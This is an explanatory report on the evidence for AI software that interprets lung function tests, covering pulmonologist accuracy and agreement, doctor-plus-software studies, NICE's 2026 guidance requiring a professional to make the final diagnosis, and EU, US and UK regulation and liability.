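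If two pulmonologists read the same test differently, at least one of them is wrong, and which answer the patient gets depends on who was on duty. Researchers measure this kind of disagreement with kappa, which corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the share of reader pairs that give the same answer for the same patient. Pₑ is the share that would agree if every reader picked answers at random, using each category as often as the whole group did. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

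Kappa for the diagnosis was 0.35. The doctors chose COPD in 21% of their readings, healthy in 19%, ILD in 14%, and the other categories less often. The squares of all these shares add up to about 0.14, which is the agreement expected by chance (Pₑ). The observed agreement (P) is then 0.14 + 0.35 × 0.86, or about 0.44, so two pulmonologists picked at random would give the same patient the same diagnosis about 44% of the time.

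For patterns, kappa was 0.67, so by the same calculation about 77% of pairs agreed. Topalovic and colleagues say this value shows "common agreement" in their abstract and "considerable" disagreement in their results, so the verbal labels for kappa are a poor guide. Agreement of 77% is low for a task that consists of applying written rules.

Established specialists were right in 45% of cases and trainees in 43.6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. University hospitals did no better than other hospitals.

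The doctors were more often right when they were confident, but they were still wrong almost half the time. They were "sure" or "absolutely sure" of 52.5% of their readings, and 51.8% of those were correct, which implies that about 37% of the rest were correct.

The software's probabilities were a better warning of its errors. Seven of its nine wrong suggestions had a probability below 50%, and the other two were barely above it. This suggests a more cautious approach, in which the software makes the reading alone when its probability is high and a doctor reads the rest. How much work that would save depends on how many correct suggestions also have low probabilities, as the one for the 34-year-old man with COPD did.

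Software avoids this kind of disagreement, because the same program returns the same answer for the same numbers in every hospital. But a patient's numbers still vary from day to day, and a systematic error in the program affects patients at every clinic that uses it, rather than just one doctor's patients.

### How fair the comparison was

The perfect score on patterns was almost guaranteed, because the software applies the same 2005 rules that the researchers used to define the right pattern.

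Some of the doctors' errors on patterns also came from a dispute over how to define obstruction. Four patients had a ratio below 0.70 but above the lower limit of normal. The doctors called them obstructed in 216 readings, which is correct under the 0.70 rule but counted as an error here. Accepting those readings would raise the doctors' score only to about 78%, so most of the errors had other causes.

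There is still a good argument for automation here, because patterns are defined by rules and a computer applies rules more reliably than a person does. But the rules have to be complete and up to date. Ayed and colleagues report that their DrPFT program, which also sorts patients by pattern, cannot yet identify several profiles in the guidelines, including weak breathing muscles and poor effort.

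The 82% is a more meaningful result, because the reference diagnosis came from outside the software. The main objection is that the doctors had much less information than they would in a clinic, where a pulmonologist takes a full history, listens to the chest, and can look at scans and blood tests. The software had no scans either, but Topalovic and colleagues accept that they underestimated what pulmonologists can do. They argue that the experiment represents the first encounter with a patient, and that it measured how much a reader can get out of the tests and a brief history.

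The answer options also put the doctors at a disadvantage. Doctors chose "other" in 333 readings, or about 6%, and all of these were wrong because the researchers had left out three patients with conditions such as lung cancer or heart disease. The software had no "other" option. This helped it in the experiment but would be a weakness in a real clinic, where it would have to give a patient with heart failure one of its eight labels. If one patient in ten had a condition outside its categories, 82% accuracy on the rest would mean 74% accuracy overall.

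Rare diseases were over-represented in the 2019 test. Other obstructive disease, neuromuscular disease, chest deformity and blood vessel disease accounted for 16 of the 50 patients, or 32%. Das and colleagues later classified 794 people who had full lung function tests at the same hospital, and only about 13% fell into these categories. Reweighting the 2019 results to match that mix raises the doctors' accuracy to roughly 54% and the software's to roughly 90%. These figures are crude because the test included only five healthy people, but they suggest that the unusual mix of patients lowered both scores but did not create the gap between them.

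All 50 patients attended one hospital, which also supplied much of the training data and the clinicians who decided the reference diagnoses, so the software could have learned how that hospital tends to label patients. But Leuven's own pulmonologists were among the readers, and no hospital's doctors averaged more than 51%, so local habits probably explain little of the difference. Every patient in the training data and the test was white, so the experiment doesn't show how the software performs on anyone else.

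The sample was also small, at 50 patients. The researchers report a p-value below 0.0001, but their test compared the software's score with the spread among doctors and did not account for chance in which patients were included. The margin of error around the software's 82% runs from about 69% to 90%. That range includes the 74% and 76% that the same model scored in earlier tests, which are safer estimates of its accuracy on Leuven's patients.

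Topalovic and Janssens, who co-founded ArtiQ, declared no relevant interests in the 2019 paper, and a Flemish government agency funded the work. By 2020, Topalovic listed ArtiQ as an affiliation in *Applications of artificial intelligence and machine learning in respiratory medicine* (Gonem, Janssens and colleagues, 2020). Tests by people with no stake in the product therefore deserve extra weight.

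### The comparison with expert panels

Topalovic and colleagues also compared the software with groups of experts. In the earlier Belgian study, local groups of doctors who saw only the history and lung function results had named the right disease in 77% of cases. Topalovic and colleagues conclude that the software can use the information in these tests as well as a group of experts can, but much faster and with complete consistency.

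If groups of doctors can reach 77% from the tests and a history, then individual doctors in the 2019 experiment were missing much of the information these contain. No hospital can convene a panel for every lung function test, so software that performs like a panel would be worth having.

This comparison does not show that software is better than a panel. The two scores come from different patients, and a five-point difference is well within the margin of error for a sample of 50. The panels may also have had an advantage, because local meetings of doctors decided the final diagnosis, voting when they could not agree. If the same people attended both, the panels were partly scored against their own members' judgments.

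The study prompted letters to the *European Respiratory Journal*, which had published it. Topalovic, Das and Janssens (2019) replied to one of them in June, in *Artificial intelligence for pulmonary function test interpretation*. In July the journal printed a letter by Christophe Delclaux, *No need for pulmonologists to interpret pulmonary function tests*. The title is blunt, but it leaves open whether software or another kind of specialist should do the reading.

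### What later work has found

The 44.6% figure has not held up as a general estimate of how well pulmonologists read these tests. In the second phase of the study by Das and colleagues, 62 pulmonologists from across Europe read 24 new cases. Before they saw the software's suggestions, they were right in 69.3% of cases, according to Alobaidi.

Several differences could explain the higher score. The doctors had no time limit, the reports used colours to mark abnormal results, and there was no "other" category. The researchers had also replaced any case in which the reference diagnosis was in doubt.

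The software was right in 15 of the 24 cases, or 62.5%, so these doctors beat it without help. But the researchers had deliberately lowered its score by replacing three cases it got right with three it got wrong, to see how doctors respond to bad suggestions. Without the swap it would have scored 18 out of 24, or 75%, which is about six points ahead of the average pulmonologist, compared with 37 points in 2019. The replacement cases may also have been harder for the doctors, in which case the real gap was smaller still.

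After seeing the software's suggestions, the same doctors were right in 74.6% of cases, about 12 points above the software alone. This is evidence against letting the software read the tests by itself, although the swap had lowered the software's score.

Doctors still disagree when they interpret lung function tests. In a 2025 study, *Application of Artificial Intelligence in the Interpretation of Pulmonary Function Tests*, pulmonologists named the pattern from spirometry and limited clinical data, and the kappa for agreement between them was 0.46. It was 0.67 in 2019, when the readers also had lung volumes and diffusing capacity.

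Accuracy depends heavily on which software does the reading. A 2026 study, *Accuracy and reproducibility of a large language model in assessing spirometry*, tested a widely available general-purpose chatbot model. The model was good at spotting individual technical faults and rarely reported a bronchodilator response that wasn't there. It was weaker at judging whether a whole test was acceptable and at choosing between several interpretations, and the study concluded that it was not reliable enough to read tests independently. Language models improve quickly, so this result may not apply to newer ones, but the results of a purpose-built program like the Leuven model don't show how accurate a chatbot is.

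### Where there is no specialist

Software could improve access to lung function testing even if it reads the tests no better than a pulmonologist. Most people with a cough or breathlessness first see a general practitioner or a nurse, and the alternative to software may be a reading by someone with little training, or no test at all. A 2024 article in Practice Nurse, a magazine for nurses in general practice, argues that routine use of AI could help practices offer spirometry despite shortages of staff and training, reach underserved patients, and detect diseases that practices often miss, such as interstitial lung disease.

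The 82% result cannot directly support this argument because the 2019 software needed lung volumes and diffusing capacity. General practices would therefore use a spirometry-only version such as ArtiQ.Spiro, whose accuracy has to be assessed separately. There is some encouraging evidence for COPD, for which Sunjaya, Edwards and Harvey (2025) report high sensitivity and specificity in *Validation of artificial intelligence spirometry diagnostic support software in primary care*.

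Software also cannot perform the test. Someone has to coach the patient through a full breath in and a long, hard blow out, and a practice without trained staff may produce poor results that no program can correct. A program that grades the blows can help by flagging those that need repeating, but this solves only part of the problem.

### Who stops short of it

The researchers who produced the strongest evidence for this view do not hold it. Topalovic and colleagues describe their software as a "powerful decision support tool" for clinicians. Das and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, call the claim that AI will soon replace clinicians "irrational". They argue that AI does narrow tasks, while clinicians also treat and manage patients and bring empathy to their care.

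This is a good reply to anyone who wants to replace doctors, but it has little bearing on who should read the test. A pulmonologist who no longer interprets lung function results still has all those other duties and has more time for them. Their finding that assisted doctors beat the software alone is a stronger reply, though the swapped cases make it hard to know how much the doctors added.

Gonem and colleagues similarly conclude that current networks cannot replace the radiologist's report on a chest X-ray but could act as a second reader and catch errors of perception. One of their reasons is that the program they discuss did not use the patient's clinical background. Lung function software has a similar limitation, since it receives a few facts about the patient and none of the conversation.

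Topalovic and colleagues also wrote that the software would prove its usefulness if it shortened the time to a final diagnosis, reduced the number of tests patients need, and prevented misdiagnoses. Their experiment could not measure any of these, because it used 50 old cases and no patient's care depended on the answers.

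## The case for doctor and software reading together

The researchers who built the Leuven model want it to advise a doctor, who reads the test first, then sees the software's suggestion and the reasons for it, and then keeps or changes the diagnosis. They expect this to be more accurate than the doctor or the software alone, because the two make different mistakes and a doctor can often tell which answer is better. There is good evidence that the mistakes differ, but the evidence that pulmonologists can pick the better answer comes mainly from one experiment with 78 of them.

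### Different mistakes

Suppose 100 people have a disease, and the software finds 95 of them while a doctor finds 85. The doctor may have found all five of the people the software missed, or none of them, so the two together could find anywhere from 95 to 100. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* (2026) makes the general point that software with higher accuracy than a doctor gets more patients right, but may still get some patients wrong whom the doctor gets right.

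Doctors and software sometimes miss entirely different cases. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* (2025) covers brain scans of emergency patients at several centres. Radiologists missed 12 cases of bleeding and the software missed 45, but none was missed by both. The software also raised a false alarm in 12.65% of scans without bleeding, compared with 0.17% for the radiologists. Treating every alarm from either as real would have caught all the bleeding, but with a false alarm in about one in eight scans without bleeding.

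Language models and doctors also differ in what they miss. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) compared five models with physicians on 2,133 written cases. Four of the models beat the average physician. But when a model left the right diagnosis off its list of five, an individual physician had named it in 30% to 38% of cases, depending on the model. When the physician missed it, the model had named it in 31% to 51%. Merged lists, which gave more weight to higher-ranked diagnoses and more accurate sources, were more accurate than those of either physicians or models, including on respiratory cases. The models were of the GPT-4 generation, and newer ones probably leave doctors less to correct.

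In the 2019 lung function experiment by Topalovic and colleagues, the software was much better at recognising asthma, and the pulmonologists were better at recognising "other obstructive disease". Some of the doctors' errors were slips in applying rules. They called 376 of 5,900 readings a mixed pattern, although no patient had one, and only 59% of their "restrictive" readings were correct. A program does not make these slips, but the software was not given the breathing curves and symptoms that the doctors could see.

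When a doctor and software make different mistakes, the difference is useful only if someone can tell which of them is right about a given patient. *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) illustrates the difficulty with chest X-rays read separately by software and one emergency physician. Counting an X-ray as abnormal when either reader did raised sensitivity to 90.0%, but lowered specificity to 90.0%, from 97.0% for the software alone. Counting it as abnormal only when both did raised specificity to 99.5%, but sensitivity was 45.0%. These figures were calculated from finished readings. A doctor who sees the software's answer may behave differently, and judging each case on its merits might work better or worse than either fixed rule.

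### The Leuven experiment

Das and colleagues tested how well pulmonologists interpret lung function tests with the help of software, in a study published in 2023. In phase 1, 16 of the 25 invited pulmonologists from University Hospitals Leuven took part. After these doctors improved with the software's help, the researchers ran phase 2 with 62 of the 88 pulmonologists they had invited from across Europe. Each phase used its own set of 24 patients: four each with COPD, asthma, interstitial lung disease and healthy lungs, and two each with neuromuscular disease, chest deformity, blood vessel disease and other obstructive disease. Two pulmonologists had agreed on every reference diagnosis after seeing the patient's full record.

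The doctors worked online after a short tutorial. For each patient, they read the full test report with a note on smoking and symptoms, named a preferred diagnosis and up to three others in order, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They then saw the same report with the software's probabilities and its bar charts of Shapley values, and answered again. Each doctor made 48 readings in total.

The preferred diagnosis counted as right if it matched the reference diagnosis, and the differential diagnosis if the doctor's list included the reference diagnosis.

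| Measure | Phase 1, doctor alone | Phase 1, with software | Phase 2, doctor alone | Phase 2, with software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred diagnosis right | 65.1% | 75.5% | 69.3% | 74.6% |
| Differential diagnosis right | 85.4% | 94.8% | 81.7% | 90.4% |
| Additional diagnoses listed | 1.86 | 1.80 | 1.67 | 1.64 |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.71 | 3.98 | 3.93 | 4.03 |
| Agreement between doctors (kappa) | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.63 |

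With the software's help, the average doctor's preferred diagnosis was right for 2.5 more patients out of 24 in phase 1, and for 1.3 more in phase 2. The researchers had planned the study around a gain of three patients. The gain in the differential diagnosis was about two patients in each phase. Since the lists did not get longer, the doctors must have replaced wrong entries with better ones. This matters because a doctor is unlikely to test for a disease that is not on the list.

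Agreement between doctors also rose. If chance agreement was about 0.14, as in the 2019 experiment, the kappa values in phase 2 imply that the share of pairs of doctors who gave the same preferred diagnosis rose from about 60% to 68%. Some of this increase would happen with any software, because doctors who see the same suggestion tend to converge on it even when it is wrong.

The doctors changed something on their list in 55% of cases in phase 1 and 48% in phase 2, and changed the preferred diagnosis in 27% and 18%. In phase 2, the 18 changes of preferred diagnosis per 100 readings produced a net gain of only about five correct answers. So at most 12 of the 18 can have replaced a wrong answer with a right one, and the rest went from right to wrong or from one wrong answer to another.

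Doctors were more likely to change an answer they had been unsure of. In phase 2, their initial confidence on a five-point scale averaged 3.76 when they later changed the list and 4.09 when they did not. Advice should have more influence when the doctor is unsure, but this difference is small. When doctors changed the list, the share of lists that included the right disease rose from 73% to 91%.

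In phase 2, experience made no clear difference to the accuracy of the assisted doctors. But only 12 of the 62 had less than five years of experience, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. All 62 were lung specialists, and Das and colleagues expect doctors with less practice in reading these tests to benefit more. SPIRO-AID, a trial with primary care clinicians, addresses that question.

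### The nine wrong suggestions

In each phase the software's preferred diagnosis was wrong for nine of the 24 patients. On those nine, the doctors did slightly worse with the software than without it, a statistically significant drop. Some doctors had therefore given up a correct diagnosis after seeing the software's wrong one.

The doctors improved much more on the other 15 patients. Their accuracy on these patients must have risen by at least 17 percentage points in phase 1 and 9 in phase 2 to produce the overall gains. They also rated their agreement with the software higher when it was right than when it was wrong. Das and colleagues conclude that there was little risk of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong.

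This conclusion may be too optimistic, because the software often ranked the correct diagnosis second. Its top two suggestions included the reference diagnosis for 22 patients in phase 1 and 21 in phase 2. The correct disease was therefore its second suggestion in seven of the nine cases it got wrong in phase 1, and in six of the nine in phase 2. A doctor could reject the first suggestion and still follow the software's advice by choosing the second. Only five patients in the study had a disease outside the top two suggestions, which is too few to show how doctors cope when both are wrong.

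The procedure also protected the doctors' independent judgement, because they answered before seeing the software's suggestion and had no time limit. In a busy clinic, the software's report may arrive with the test results, so the doctor never forms an independent opinion. The doctors in the study may still have been inclined to agree with the software. Their enthusiasm for AI averaged 3.56 out of 5 in phase 1 and 3.92 in phase 2, which the researchers describe as a bias towards accepting its decisions.

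### Whether the pair beat the software

The paper concludes that a pulmonologist with the software is better than either one alone, and Alobaidi repeats this in a 2026 review. The comparison with unaided doctors is sound within its limits. The comparison with the software is much weaker, because the study deliberately swapped cases to hold the software's score down to 62.5% in both phases. The assisted doctors scored 13 points above that in phase 1 and 12 points above it in phase 2.

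Still, the assisted doctors' 74.6% can't fairly be compared with the 75% that the software would have scored without the swap. If the software had scored 75%, the doctors would have seen more correct suggestions and scored higher too. Das and colleagues likewise argue that a random selection of patients would have shown a larger gain over unaided doctors. The swap therefore understated how much the software helps doctors and overstated the pair's lead over the software alone.

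A rough calculation shows how much the assisted doctors' lead over the software shrinks when the software is right more often. Suppose that the assisted doctors in phase 2 were right in 90% of readings when the software was right. To average 74.6% overall, they must have been right in about 49% of readings when it was wrong, since (15 × 90 + 9 × 49) / 24 is 74.6. If both rates stay the same and the software is right for 75% of patients, the assisted doctors score 0.75 × 90 + 0.25 × 49, or about 80%, and their lead falls from 12 points to 5.

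The 90% is a guess, so the table also gives the results for 85% and 95%. In each column, the doctors' accuracy on the software's errors is the value that reproduces the phase 2 average.

| Software alone | Assisted doctors, if right in 85% of readings when the software is right | If 90% | If 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62.5% (as tested) | 74.6% | 74.6% | 74.6% |
| 75% (without the swap) | 78.1% | 79.7% | 81.4% |
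| 82% (2019 experiment) | 80.0% | 82.6% | 85.2% |

Without the swap, the pair would probably still have been ahead, by three to six points. If the software were right for 82% of patients, the pair might or might not be ahead. The calculation assumes that doctors would treat suggestions the same way if the software made fewer errors. That may be optimistic, because people may check a program less carefully when it is usually right.

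The assisted doctors also had a small lead in the differential diagnosis, of about three points in both phases. This is hard to interpret because the doctors listed more diseases than the software, which gave them more chances to include the right one. The software listed two, while the doctors listed an average of 2.8 in phase 1 and 2.6 in phase 2.

A smaller study of the commercial version points the other way. In *ArtiQ.PFT*, a conference abstract, Desbordes, Steinwender and colleagues (2023) gave 60 cases to 20 pulmonologists in Austria, Switzerland and Romania. The first and last authors worked for ArtiQ. The pulmonologists' preferred diagnosis was right in 44.1% of cases without the software and 63.0% with it. The abstract gives no score for the software alone. If the software was right about as often as in earlier tests, these doctors did considerably worse with it than it would have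 done alone, because they kept too many of their own wrong answers.

They still gained more than three times as much as the doctors in phase 2 of the Leuven experiment, perhaps because they started 25 points lower. That fits the idea that weaker readers benefit more, but the two studies used different patients, and their cases may have been harder.

### A second look or a second opinion

The Leuven experiment had no separate control group. Every doctor read each test first without the software and then with it, so some of the improvement could have come from seeing the same report twice, a possible learning effect that Das and colleagues acknowledge. They chose this design partly because few pulmonologists were available and partly because it matches how they want the software used, with the doctor forming an opinion and then checking it against the software.

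They also point out that every changed answer included at least one of the software's suggestions. This is weaker evidence of the software's influence than it seems. The software's top two suggestions included the right disease for about 90% of patients, so a doctor who improved just by thinking again would usually have chosen one of them too. A second group of doctors who read each test twice without software would have shown whether the software caused the improvement.

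Because the doctors always saw the bar charts along with the suggestion, Das and colleagues call for a controlled study with and without explanations.

In a similar small study in sleep medicine, *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, 2025), eight specialists marked brief awakenings in overnight recordings by hand, with software that gave no reasons, or with software that showed its reasoning. The software's help was available either from the start or only as a check afterwards. As a check, the software that showed its reasoning improved the median score for individual events by about 30% more than the software that didn't. That supports both the explanations and the order of work in Leuven. But Kraft scored the specialists against the same clinical standard used to train the software, which favours anyone who follows the software.

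However, Michigan Medicine's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that explanations did not protect clinicians from biased software when they diagnosed acute respiratory failure. An explanation helps only if the doctor understands it and can see what is wrong with it.

### How much the gain is worth

All the patients in the Leuven experiment were white, and all had their tests at the hospital that had supplied much of the model's training data. A third had one of the four rarer types of disease, far more than in an ordinary clinic. With only 24 patients in each phase, a few unusual cases could shift the result. As in the 2019 experiment, the p-values do not account for this. The gain in accuracy of the preferred diagnosis was nearly twice as large in phase 1 as in phase 2.

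ArtiQ's co-founders, Topalovic and Janssens, co-wrote the paper, and a Flemish research grant to ArtiQ and KU Leuven paid for the study. The paper declares these interests. ArtiQ sells its software as support for doctors, so the finding that doctors do best with it suits the company. However, the researchers are open about the study's weaknesses, including the swap of patients.

According to the paper on the experiment, the improvements in accuracy were "small and may be clinically not very relevant". The doctors in the experiment did not have further tests, which in a clinic might correct many of the same mistakes without any software.

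The software could still help by changing which of these tests a doctor orders, and how soon. Desbordes and colleagues asked their pulmonologists what they would do next for each patient, and 15% of the answers were different with the software. Doctors chose immediate further investigation or a follow-up appointment instead of starting treatment or sending the patient back to the general practitioner. The abstract does not report whether the new plans were better. Another test could bring forward the diagnosis of early ILD by months, but it means more appointments and worry for a healthy person.

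Das and colleagues therefore ask for randomised trials with less experienced doctors and more diverse patients. These trials would measure the total cost to the health system and the time and tests needed to reach a diagnosis.

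## The case for requiring a doctor to make the final diagnosis

People who want a clinician to make the final diagnosis can accept that software reads a lung function test better than most doctors. They argue that a diagnosis also needs a history, an examination and often other tests, so the clinician should assess the patient and treat the software's suggestion as one piece of evidence. They add that someone has to be accountable for the decision, and that nobody has shown that the software makes patients healthier. NICE took this position in its guidance of 2 April 2026 (HTG776), which lets general practices in England use one program on condition that a healthcare professional makes the final diagnosis.

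### What the test leaves out

Breathlessness often comes from the heart rather than the lungs. NICE therefore expects a GP to consider all possible causes before ordering a breathing test. It also advises against diagnosing lung disease from symptoms alone, because different diseases share symptoms.

A positive reading is less likely to be correct when the disease is rare or the patient's own risk is low. If a program has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, it is eight times as likely to suggest COPD for someone who has the disease as for someone who doesn't. Two men of 60 have the same height and identical spirometry, and the program suggests COPD for both. The first has smoked for 40 years and coughs every morning, so his doctor puts the chance of COPD at 50% before the test. The program's suggestion raises the odds from 1:1 to 8:1, or 89%. The second has never smoked and became breathless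 after a chest infection, so his doctor starts at 5%. His odds rise from 1:19 to 8:19, or 30%. A program that receives only spirometry, age, sex and height can't distinguish between the two men because it doesn't have their smoking history or symptoms.

In NICE's *Draft Guidance Collated Comments*, the respiratory consultants who founded LungHealth wrote that one should "never make a diagnosis based on lung function testing alone". They feared that undertrained staff would copy a diagnosis from the report and miss the real cause of the symptoms. They had a commercial interest, since their software takes staff through a structured history, but the Association of Respiratory Nurses asked NICE to make the same point.

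The argument shows that a diagnosis needs more than the test, but not that a person has to combine the test with the other information. LungHealth's own program combines a patient's history with spirometry, and future programs could also use scans and blood tests. Adding a symptom score did not make the Leuven model more accurate, but supporters of requiring a doctor can reply that a questionnaire captures less than a consultation. A doctor chooses each question based on the previous answer, and may notice swollen ankles that point to heart failure.

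### What NICE allowed

General practices and community diagnostic centres can use ArtiQ.Spiro for three years and pay for it from core NHS funds. The guidance sets three conditions:

- A healthcare professional assesses the patient first, oversees the software's use and makes the final diagnosis.
- The company, Clario, gathers the evidence that NICE has asked for.
- The software has the necessary regulatory approvals, including the NHS's own check on digital products.

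NICE will contact Clario every year and can change or withdraw the guidance if the evidence is not being collected. After three years it will decide whether the NHS should use the software routinely. The first condition refers to a "healthcare professional", so a suitably trained nurse could make the diagnosis.

The draft recommendations, reproduced in Pulse's *GPs should use AI to interpret spirometry tests, NICE proposes*, lacked that condition and required only the evidence and the approvals. Colivicchi (2026), in *Use AI to interpret spirometry tests in general practice says NICE*, reports that NICE expected the tools to let "less experienced staff" perform and interpret the tests. The Association for Respiratory Technology and Physiology (ARTP), which certifies people who perform spirometry in Britain, objected that managers might take this as a reason to replace specialists. NICE added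 the condition after this objection. The change was smaller than it seems, because NICE's assessors had already noted that the regulatory approvals for all the products require a clinician to confirm the diagnosis.

NICE held back three other products because it had too little evidence to judge them.

| Product | Studies found | What they covered | NICE's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArtiQ.Spiro | 11 | Included a randomised trial with primary care clinicians | Use for three years while gathering evidence |
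| LungHealth | 9 | None compared its diagnoses with a reference diagnosis | More research first |
| GoSpiro | 1 | Whether patients found the device easy to use at home | More research first |
| EasyOne Connect | 0 | Nothing | More research first |

In the randomised trial SPIRO-AID, clinicians with ArtiQ.Spiro named the right disease more often than those without it. Even so, NICE worried that the software might label healthy people as ill.

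LungHealth's founders protested that their studies covered thousands of patients. In one, a review using the software found that 21.1% of 5,221 people on COPD registers did not have COPD. NICE replied that the study had no comparison group and included only people who already had a diagnosis. In another LungHealth study, before the software was used, a review of records and old spirometry found that only 55.9% of 6,892 people on COPD registers met the criteria for COPD. NICE's assessors concluded that clinicians could find some of these mistakes without the software.

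### What patients want

Lay members of NICE's committee stressed that diagnoses should be early and accurate. The committee heard that many people would trust a diagnosis from a less experienced member of staff supported by software, while some would prefer a more experienced person. It also discussed patients who struggle to reach a hospital because they cannot walk far or afford the journey, and neurodivergent patients, who may be more comfortable being tested in a familiar place.

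The assessors also reviewed interviews with nine patients having spirometry in primary care. The patients thought AI was probably a good addition and hoped for faster results, but they wanted clinicians to keep oversight of the report and the diagnosis. A sample of nine is too small to show how common these opinions are. The wishes for speed and oversight may conflict, since a nearby clinic may have nobody qualified to oversee the report.

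### The clinic pilots

Most evidence on the software comes from old records. Three small pilots tested ArtiQ.Spiro on patients as they came in for care, and employees of ArtiQ helped run two of them.

Healio's *AI-based software for spirometry interpretation improves primary care diagnostic accuracy* (2024) describes a three-month pilot in six Belgian practices. The GPs (six, according to NICE) were right about 41% of patients after a clinical evaluation alone and about 68% with spirometry and the software. Because the GPs received the test and the software together, the 27-point gain may come mostly from the test itself. Three pulmonologists set the reference diagnosis using the same data as the software and relevant parts of the patients' records.

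The software alone agreed with the pulmonologists in 88% of cases according to Healio, or 82% according to NICE. The GPs agreed with the pulmonologists in only 68%, even though the GPs had met the patients. This counts against the assumption that knowing the patient makes the final diagnosis more accurate. However, the comparison somewhat favours the software, because the pulmonologists relied on much of the same data as the software.

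The second pilot took place in Sunderland, in north-east England, and is the study behind the Practice Nurse article. Adams, Smets and colleagues (2024), in *Using artificial intelligence to improve spirometry provision*, followed 51 patients of one nurse and one GP for five months. The clinicians made their own diagnosis before looking at the software's report. Their diagnosis agreed with the software's in 44 cases (86%) and disagreed in five, and the result was missing for the other two.

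In two of the five disagreements, the clinicians rejected the software's suggestion because it did not fit the patient's history. In another two, the software suggested ILD, which the clinicians had missed. They changed their minds, and a chest clinic later confirmed ILD in both patients. The fifth was inconclusive. No expert checked the 44 cases in which the software and the clinicians agreed, and both could have been wrong. The nurse held ARTP accreditation and the GP was working towards it, so they were better trained than most primary care staff.

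Adams and colleagues report that the average time to interpret a test fell from 10.6 minutes without the software to 5.6 minutes with it. But the clinicians always used the software on a test they had just read without it, so the second reading would have been quicker anyway.

The third pilot, APRIL, is the only one that assigned patients at random. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *AI in PRImary Care Spirometry Pathways for Diagnosis of Lung Disease* lists 63 patients from Hillingdon, Leicestershire and West Hampshire. GPs receive the usual spirometry report for every patient, and for one group they also receive the software's interpretation and quality check. Researchers ask patients about their quality of life and use of health services after one week, three months and six months.

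APRIL has finished recruiting, but its results have not been published. Royal Brompton & Harefield, the hospital trust that runs the trial, says in *The APRIL study* that they will come "at a later date". They will not settle whether the software improves diagnosis, because the trial is meant to test whether a larger one is feasible. APRIL has about 30 patients in each group, and a trial would need nearly 400 in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct diagnoses from 50% to 60%.

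### Outcomes that no study has measured

NICE found no study that reported long-term outcomes for any of the products. The outcomes it lists are deaths, illness, time to diagnosis, staff time, referrals to hospital for diagnosis, and hospital admissions. A more accurate reading may improve these, but only if it changes what happens to the patient. It may change nothing if the GP would have sent the patient to a chest clinic anyway.

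The closest evidence on time to diagnosis is a study that ran ArtiQ's software on old spirometry from 109 people who later died of ILD. None had been diagnosed with ILD when they were tested, up to seven years before death. The software ranked ILD first for 29 of them (27%), so it might have brought some diagnoses forward. But because everyone tested had the disease, the study cannot show how many healthy people the software would also have flagged. It also cannot show whether an earlier diagnosis would have prolonged anyone's life.

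NICE's *Evidence generation plan for digital technologies for applying algorithms to spirometry* (2026) lists "no evidence" for the software's effect on the NHS care pathway, quality of life and different groups of patients. Clario must now help to fill these gaps. The plan proposes a study that follows patients for at least 12 months and compares people diagnosed with the software's help to similar people given standard care. The study would record false positives and false negatives, waiting lists, time to an accurate diagnosis, and which staff used the software.

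This study would not test the requirement for a professional to make the final diagnosis, because a professional would still make it for every patient in the software group. The plan's optional first stage, a "silent evaluation", could come closer to testing it. The software would run on real patients without clinicians seeing its output, so researchers could see where its suggestions differed from the clinicians' decisions.

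Neither side has evidence on patient outcomes to support its position. Nobody has shown that patients do better when a professional has to confirm the software's reading. Supporters of the requirement can answer that clinicians already make the diagnosis, so anyone who wants to remove them should have to show that doing so is safe.

### What the law requires at the end of 2026

The European Union usually puts software that gives information for diagnosis in class IIa of medical devices, or in a higher class if a wrong decision could do serious harm. An independent body has to assess a class IIa device before it goes on sale, while makers of most class I devices certify their own products. Britain accepts devices with the European mark. NICE lists ArtiQ.Spiro, GoSpiro and EasyOne Connect as class IIa and LungHealth as class I. The approval covers the use declared by the maker, which includes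 a clinician confirming the diagnosis, so a clinic that let the software diagnose alone would be using it outside its approval.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include AI medical devices that need independent assessment. That would cover a class IIa program based on machine learning. A program that only applies rules written by people probably falls outside the Act's definition of AI. Makers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or override the output. Clinics must assign this oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. These duties do not require a doctor to make each diagnosis, so NICE's condition is stricter on this point.

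The Act's high-risk duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The Act set them to start in August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to a year, to August 2028. The Act does not bind British clinics, but a company that sells the same program in both markets would probably build it to meet the European rules.

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, and it must let clinicians review the basis for its recommendations so that they do not rely mainly on the software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which applies the law, relaxed its guidance in January 2026, but it cannot waive conditions set by Congress. A program that analyses the breathing curve would probably count as a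 device. One that uses only the numbers in a finished report is more likely to qualify for the exemption, but its maker would still have to explain the basis for each suggestion. A chart of Shapley values might not be enough, since it can make a wrong suggestion look reasonable.

### Who is liable

English courts judge a doctor by whether a responsible body of medical opinion would support what the doctor did, as long as that opinion is logically defensible. A court would consider a software suggestion as one of the facts. A doctor could be negligent for accepting a suggestion of COPD without asking about the patient's heart. Rejecting the suggestion for a good reason, such as a normal scan, is probably not negligent, even if the software turns out to be right. NICE states that its guidance does not override a professional's responsibility to make the right decision for the individual patient.

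The software's maker can also be liable if a defect in the software harms a patient. An EU directive on product liability, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, explicitly counts software as a product. A patient who proves that a defect caused the harm need not prove that the maker was careless. But a wrong suggestion is not necessarily a defect, since no diagnostic test is always right.

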